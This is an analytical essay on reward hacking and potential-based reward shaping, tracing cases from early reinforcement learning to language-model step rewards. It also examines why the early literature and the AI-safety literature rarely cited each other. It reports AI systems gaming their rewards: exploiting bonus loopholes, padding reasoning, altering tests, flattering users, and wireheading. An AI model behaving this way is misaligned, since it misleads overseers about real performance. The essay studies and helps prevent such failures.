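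The method estimates the chance of success from a given point by how often a second model, the "prover", succeeds when it continues from there. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one from almost nowhere, so neither helps distinguish good steps from bad ones. Using the model's own chances would add nothing, because ordinary training already accounts for them. The prover therefore has to differ from the model, and it can even be weaker. The method needed five to six times fewer samples and was over 6% more accurate than training on a learned score for the whole answer.

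Over a complete answer, the changes in the prover's chance of success cancel as they do in the theorem. But training credits each step only with its own change, not the later ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Suppose one step gives the model a 50% chance of success and raises the prover's chance by 30 percentage points, while another gives the model a 60% chance and leaves the prover's unchanged. If the model's chance and the change in the prover's chance count equally, the first step scores 0.8 and the second 0.6, so training favors the step that currently gives the model a lower chance of success. Setlur and colleagues argue that rewarding such steps helps the model explore.

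*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) identified a loophole in MRT, another progress reward, which a different group published in 2025. For each part of a correct solution, MRT paid a bonus proportional to 1 minus the chance of success at the start of that part. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success, takes a wrong turn that lowers it to 20%, and then recovers to 80%. The detour adds 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 to the bonuses, before weighting. If the reward were the change in the chance of success, the detour would earn −0.6 and then +0.6, for a total of 0.

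During training with MRT, the share of parts that lowered the chance of success rose in spikes. The spikes are consistent with the model exploiting the loophole but don't prove that it did. Elsewhere in the paper, Ai and colleagues describe MRT's reward as "not hackable".

Their own method rewards changes in the chance, minus a penalty that grows with the length of each part. This deliberately gives up the guarantee so that the model prefers short solutions. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and five math benchmarks, average accuracy was 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points higher than with training on final answers alone, and answers were 23% to 32% shorter. But the penalty could create a new loophole. When it was too strong, the model cut its reasoning short instead of solving the problem.

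### What counts as a state for a language model

The theorem behind potential-based shaping holds for large state spaces, so it can apply to a language model, whose state is the whole text so far. This answers one defense of the method's long neglect, which is that language models have no small set of states, like the bicycle's position and distance to the goal, on which to define a potential. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) defines potentials on an agent's entire history and shows that the best actions stay the same, provided that the shaping uses the same discount factor as the return and the potential after the last turn is zero.

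The potential can come from trial completions like those that Ai and colleagues used. Training with eight parts per solution took 17% more compute than training with one. But trial completions work only for tasks where a program can check the answer.

The condition about the last turn matters more for language models than it did for the bicycle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which is for people who build language model systems, describes a "loop immunity", meaning that an agent that returns to the same state has gained nothing from the shaping. A language model never returns to the same state, because every token makes the text longer. Padding can therefore raise the potential for a while, and the model loses that gain only because the potential drops to zero at the end.

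*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) cites the theorem but derives a reward that doesn't meet this condition. The reward sums the differences in potential over an answer, which leaves one bonus for the quality of the finished reasoning. The 1999 proof requires that bonus to be zero. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, scores whole attempts and only approximates the potential. It therefore presents the theorem as an argument that its reward is sound, not as a guarantee.

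Recent papers also seem to disagree about potentials that change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) says the standard guarantee then no longer applies directly, while *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 proof that it still holds. Both can be right, because the shaping terms still cancel if the program uses the same potential for a state when the agent enters and leaves it, even if that potential changes by the next visit.

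### Comparing a reward with people's judgments

A designer can also test a reward before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person which of two behaviors is better, calculate the return of each, and check whether the reward ranks them the same way. If there are no ties, their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is

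(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree and Q is the number on which they disagree. A reward that agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. Adding a potential doesn't change the score if all the behaviors start in the same situation.

The measure uses whole returns, so it can reveal the mistake that Booth and colleagues saw most often. In a study where 11 practitioners chose between rewards for the hungry-thirsty task, they picked a working reward 41% more often with the measure than without it.

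In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners the harder task of setting the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw 15 pairs of videos, an expert's preferences and the returns under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with these six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were small and individual results varied widely. Participants who saw the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers then trained reward models to maximize an approximation of the coefficient.

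The coefficient covers only the behaviors that people compare, so a reward for progress toward the goal can get a perfect score if nobody includes a bicycle riding in circles among them.

### How far learned rewards escaped the old problems

Much of the early advice assumes that a person writes the reward function, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good story. Researchers hoped to avoid this problem by training a reward model on people's judgments. For open-ended tasks, that is a good reason to drop some of the old advice. Yang and colleagues note that even human raters disagree substantially about creative work, so a designer can't simply reward the outcome and leave the method open. That approach still works in math and code, where training with "verifiable rewards" checks only the answer or runs the tests.

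Learned rewards have not entirely replaced hand-written ones. Yang and colleagues list current methods that add reward terms for length, format, style, grammar and progress. They warn that each added term gives the model something new to exploit, and recommend developing reward shaping together with protection against reward hacking. This is close to the early advice to expect each fix to create another loophole.

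Training can also expose errors in a reward model. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that when a system uses an imperfect reward to choose among a model's answers, relying more heavily on the reward first raises the true quality of the answers and then lowers it. The reward keeps rising, so a designer needs a separate measure to see where quality starts to fall, and OpenAI had none for GPT-4o's flattery.

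Collecting more demonstrations may not settle what the reward should be, because Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited demonstrations by an expert fit many different rewards. Suppose an action leads to result A or result B with equal probability. One learned reward gives 0 for both results, and another gives +10 for A and −10 for B. Both give the action an average of 0, so the expert's behavior can't show which reward is right. If the environment changes and A becomes 60% likely, the second reward gives the action an average of +2, and an agent trained on it may start to prefer that action. Asking people whether they prefer A or B would distinguish the two rewards before the environment changes.

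## Why the two literatures had so little contact

Several papers on language models fixed step rewards without citing the bicycle study or the 1999 shaping theorem. The two literatures already had little contact in 2016, when reward hacking became part of the AI safety research agenda, although a few people and ideas did cross between them.

### What four alignment papers cite

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named five research problems concerning accidents with machine learning systems: reward hacking, harmful side effects, tasks that take too many resources to evaluate often, unsafe exploration, and situations that differ from training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the list commonly cited, so a researcher who starts from it could easily miss whatever Amodei, Olah and colleagues missed.

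The table compares its references with those of three later papers. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for robots to cope with faulty reward functions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defined the term mathematically. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed reward hacking in language and image models.

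| Paper | References | Early cases cited | 1999 shaping theorem | Singh, Lewis and Barto on reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 170 | Two papers on evolved circuits | No | No |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | 24 | None | No | Yes |
| Skalse and colleagues | 46 | One paper on an evolved circuit | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 227 | None | No | No |

None of the four papers cites the studies of the bicycle, the box-pushing and foraging robots, TAMER or GenProg. The oldest work in the 2026 survey dates from 2016. Four papers are too few to measure how separate the literatures were, but all four are about reward hacking or faulty rewards, where the early work is most relevant.

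Classical reinforcement learning had already produced a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and robots that failed to bring their pucks home, so Wang and colleagues describe the field poorly when they write that reward hacking was long a "theoretical curiosity" in it. By contrast, Liu and colleagues say in their 2025 survey of reward models that researchers first explored reward hacking in traditional reinforcement learning.

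Amodei and colleagues had made a similar judgment in 2016. They wrote that there was less prior work on wrong objectives than on exploration or changed conditions, and that work on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical, so they asked for experiments. Many of their examples were imaginary, though some closely resembled cases in the early record.

| Imagined in 2016 | Earlier case |
|---|---|
| An agent exploits a memory error in its reward function | Evolved brake software made a simulator's force calculation overflow |
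| A cleaning robot makes messes so that it can clean them up | A bicycle rode away from its goal and earned the same progress again |
| A program tampers with the sensor that counts its score | A EURISKO rule wrote its own name into the credit record |
| A robot closes its eyes so that it sees no mess | A patched program crashed the script that was checking it |

### People who worked on both sides

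Stuart Russell helped prove the 1999 theorem and in 2016 founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies alignment. He also co-wrote *Inverse Reward Design*, which his center helped fund. The paper illustrates reward hacking with a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so it can collect more, an example from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig.

The theorem applies to the vacuum cleaner. If the goal is a clean floor, a reward for collecting dust is a bonus for progress. At 1 point per gram, a robot that dumps 10 grams and collects them again gains 10 points. If it also loses 1 point for each gram it dumps, it gains nothing. Ignoring discounting, the bonus is then the change in a potential, which is the negative of the number of grams on the floor. The paper cites the textbook but not the theorem.

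Other people also made the connection. Daniel Dewey's 2014 paper *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* argued that designing rewards becomes more important and more difficult as learning systems become more general and autonomous. Amodei and colleagues cite it and thank Dewey for discussions. They also thank Victoria Krakovna, who in 2018 published a list of systems that met their stated objective without doing what their designers wanted, including the bicycle, EURISKO, and several evolved creatures and programs. In a 2020 article accompanying the list, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind warned that shaping rewards can change the best policy unless they are potential-based.

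Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) brought the history to a wider audience. Its chapter on shaping covers both Skinner's animals and the 1999 theorem, so readers could now find the early cases in one place. Wang and colleagues cite the DeepMind article but none of the older work behind it.

Some of the early researchers moved into AI alignment. Brad Knox, who developed TAMER, and Scott Niekum, who evolved reward functions in 2010, co-wrote a 2024 paper on language models that score too highly on a learned reward. Jason Yosinski, who co-wrote the anecdote collection with Lehman and colleagues, also co-wrote a 2025 paper on training language models to be honest. The 2026 survey cites both papers, so a shortage of people with experience in both fields can't fully explain the lack of contact.

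### Two ideas that crossed over

*Inverse Reward Design* starts from the reward design problem of Singh, Lewis and Barto. In their version, a designer knows the true goal and looks for the reward function that gets the best results from a limited agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed instead that the designer is the limited one and may have written a faulty reward. The robot should therefore treat the reward function as evidence about the goal. It assumes that

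P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return in training)

The average is for the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment. β represents how good the robot assumes its designer is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards are likely.

In the main experiment, a robot learns its reward in a grid world of dirt and grass, then has to reach a target in a world where 5% of the squares are lava, which the designer forgot about. The training world had no lava, so a true reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it explain the reward the designer wrote equally well, and the robot has no reason to rule out either.

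Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step and may or may not lose another 5 for stepping on lava. A direct route takes six steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes ten. The direct route scores −6 or −11, which averages −8.5, and the detour scores −10. A robot that chose the route with the better average would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst reward it considered possible, so here it would take the detour. In their simplest tests, the robot reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally did not. They note that the cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

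The method's central assumption, that a reward works in the environment its designer wrote it for, fails in an early case. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles in exactly that environment. A robot using the method would infer from their bonus that they probably wanted circles. Designers usually test and repair a reward before settling on it, which makes the assumption more reasonable. Still, when Booth and colleagues watched people design rewards for the hungry-thirsty task, more than half ended up with one whose best policy failed in some layouts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves proposed studying designers' systematic mistakes.

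The second idea to cross over was the equivalence of reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two functions. In other words, an agent can improve by one measure and get worse by the other. Suppose someone values three clean rooms equally but rewards a robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic earns 1 point, and cleaning the other two rooms earns none, although the person would prefer the second result. If the robot is also rewarded for the bedroom, no choice of rooms reverses the person's ranking, even though the kitchen still earns nothing.

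That example works because the robot chooses among a few fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can follow any policy, including ones that choose at random, two reward functions are safe in this sense only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping meets the first condition because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Their paper cites the 1999 theorem for this idea of equivalence but doesn't discuss the bicycle or the use of potentials to prevent loops.

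The definition counts two rewards as hackable even if no learning program would ever find the policies on which they disagree. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. This is one reason the proof can't replace a record of what learning systems actually did.

### Failures that stayed out of print

One explanation for the gap is that researchers seldom published their failures. Lehman and colleagues have direct evidence for this because they gathered their anecdotes from the people involved, through a call to mailing lists on digital evolution. They knew of no earlier collection.

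"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" gives several reasons why researchers rarely published stories about evolution surprising them. When evolution exploited a bug, improved something uninteresting or failed to answer the research question, researchers saw the experiment as a failure. Surprise is also subjective, while scientific papers are supposed to be objective. Because the stories circulated only among practitioners, people in other fields had little chance to hear them.

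Researchers kept sharing these stories informally even after the fields were no longer separate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel whose authors include Lehman, Clune and Krakovna, collects 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. Sixteen had not been documented before, ten years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* asked for experiments on this subject. *AI Finds A Way* reports that such stories still mostly circulate informally, and its authors have opened a public repository for new ones.

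Many failures went unpublished, which explains the gaps in the record, but not why later researchers overlooked the most useful early work, which was in print. Lenat published his account of EURISKO in 1983, Mahadevan and Connell their robot in 1991, Randløv and Alstrøm their bicycle in 1998, and Ng, Harada and Russell their theorem in 1999. Amodei and colleagues cited two papers on evolved circuits, which come from evolutionary computation, the field whose failures mostly went unpublished. But they cited none of the reinforcement learning failures described above, which were published and much closer to their subject.

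### Separate conferences and different words

The early researchers worked in separate communities. Bird and Layzell presented their evolved radio at a conference on evolutionary computation, while GenProg's developers published mainly for software engineers. A researcher who followed one field could easily miss work in the others.

Distance alone is a poor explanation, however. Amodei and colleagues cite the evolved radio, which comes from a field far from their own. On the problem of changed conditions, they cite econometrics from 1949 and a 1923 paper on agricultural experiments, which are more distant still. They also cite a paper by Ng and Russell on inferring rewards from behavior, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2000, but not the shaping theorem paper, which Ng and Russell had co-written for the same conference a year earlier. *Inverse Reward Design*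 also cites the 2000 paper but not the 1999 one.

How people classified a paper by subject may have mattered more than where it was published. Inferring a reward from behavior is obviously relevant to someone who wants machines to do what people want, but the 1999 paper presents its theorem as a result about shaping, which most people use to speed up learning. This would explain the choice in both papers, but it is a conjecture, since neither group says why it left the theorem out.

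The two literatures also used different terms. Ng, Harada and Russell wrote of "bugs" in shaping, Matarić of fortuitous rewards, Knox and Stone of positive circuits, and researchers in program repair of overfitting patches. Someone searching for "reward hacking" would have found none of them. The newer literature hasn't settled on its terms either. Wang and colleagues list reward gaming, reward overoptimization, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as synonyms or closely related terms. They cite the work by Skalse and colleagues as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

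Reward tampering usually means interfering with the process that produces the reward, while reward gaming means exploiting the reward without doing so. Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering. The terms can be useful, but they make it harder to see that EURISKO's false credit and a coding model's altered tests are the same kind of failure.

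The differences in vocabulary are well documented, but it is harder to establish how many citations they prevented. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, the first peer-reviewed work specifically on reward hacking had appeared that year. This may be right if the term is defined narrowly, but if it also covers extra rewards that make an agent prefer the wrong policy, the 1999 theorem came 23 years earlier.

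### Arguments about superintelligence

Much of the early writing on AI safety was about machines that did not yet exist. Amodei and colleagues write that public discussion of accidents focused on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective, and cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They say the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, worked at a more philosophical level and had paid little attention to modern machine learning.

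Their section on reward hacking shows the effect on the literature. The earlier research it cites is largely about "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. One example is Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box" (2011), which lets an agent alter what it perceives. An agent that maximizes reward can use the box to see whatever gives the most reward, and it then has no reason to achieve anything in the outside world.

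This work was about what an ideally capable agent would do, so researchers could reason from definitions and needed experimental results less. The early robots and programs were far from that ideal. Matarić's robots had four behaviors to choose from, and GenProg could not understand the programs it changed. Someone interested in superintelligence might reasonably have doubted that there was much to learn from them.

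The evidence for this explanation is good up to 2016. It is weaker afterward, because Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to get away from extreme scenarios and proposed problems that researchers could test on existing systems. They could have looked for precedents in robotics, but for reward hacking they mostly cited the theoretical work, probably because it was the literature that already presented it as a safety problem.

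### Games that came with a score

In the 2010s, many deep reinforcement learning researchers tested their programs on games. The rules of chess and Go determine who wins, and an Atari game displays a score, so researchers could use the result or the score as the reward and might never have to write a reward function. The experience of people like Mahadevan and Matarić, who had to calculate rewards from a few crude sensors, would then have seemed less relevant.

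Some evidence suggests that researchers had come to take the reward as given. Amodei and colleagues write that most modern systems are built on the assumption that the agent experiences its reward directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the standard mathematical description of the problem includes a reward function but no account of where it comes from.

Neither observation shows that games caused researchers to forget the early work. If games were the cause, researchers who still wrote their own rewards should have remembered that work better than those who used games. Knox and colleagues' study of self-driving cars suggests that they didn't, because none of the papers with added driving rewards that it examined in detail mentioned a guarantee like the shaping theorem's. A stronger test would compare how often papers on games and papers on robots cited the theorem before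 and after about 2015. Until someone makes that comparison, the explanation remains a conjecture.

Games also helped revive the subject. OpenAI's boat race had a ready-made score, and a short video of the boat going in circles gave safety researchers an example anyone could understand. Both Hadfield-Menell et al. and Skalse et al. cite it.

### A nuisance or a danger

The early researchers usually had another aim, such as a walking robot or a repaired program, and a false high score hindered it. Lehman and colleagues, many of whom had worked in the field for decades, say that people often saw such results as a frustrating distraction. Their account is first-hand, but it comes mainly from evolutionary computation.

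The published cases are consistent with it. Sims corrected the simulator and went on to evolve swimmers. Lenat protected part of EURISKO's code and returned to making discoveries. Exceptions included Feldt, who turned the failure into a method of finding software faults, and Ng, Harada and Russell, who looked for a general rule. But they still treated the problem as one of engineering, and had little reason to call it a danger, since failures such as a simulated bicycle riding in circles harmed nobody.

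Amodei and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the problem may have received so little study because an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. The qualification about danger is important because very simple systems had hacked their rewards since the early 1980s, but their designers could see the failure, stop the program and try again.

They also anticipated the objection that each failure is one designer's mistake and needs only its own fix. They argued in reply that the failures have general causes, such as goals that an agent can only partly observe, and that research on those causes could help with many tasks. This was a change of approach, because the early researchers had most of the examples needed for such an argument but seldom put them together, except in the work on shaping.

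Seeing these failures as a nuisance rather than a danger helps explain why earlier researchers would not have written for a safety audience. It explains less about why safety researchers didn't search the older papers, since a published failure is equally easy to cite either way.

### Would more contact have helped?

The lack of contact may not have mattered much. Reward hacking is easy to rediscover, because any designer with a faulty reward and a good enough learning program will run into it. OpenAI's researchers didn't need to know about the bicycle experiment to notice that their boat was going in circles. Dharna and colleagues argue that such behavior is common in modern AI, and that large models trained on internet data can make the old failures worse.

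Knowing about a failure didn't reliably prevent it, even within one field. Sims's published work describes tall creatures that scored by falling over. Krcah built on that work but still wrote two measures of jumping on which tall creatures could score well without jumping.

On the other hand, Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, which can make failures look more predictable than they were. Rediscovering failures can also do harm. The designer of a small simulation can run it again the next day, but OpenAI found out about GPT-4o's flattery after releasing the model to the public.

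The theory is also harder to rediscover than the failures. Gao and colleagues found the padding problem and a partial repair on their own, but they would have learned from the 1999 proof that the term left over in their repair could still change the best policy.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* cites the theorem, but for a reward that doesn't meet its conditions. More contact between the two literatures would probably have prevented few of the first failures, but it could have saved some of the work on repairs if the people who read the proof had also checked its conditions.
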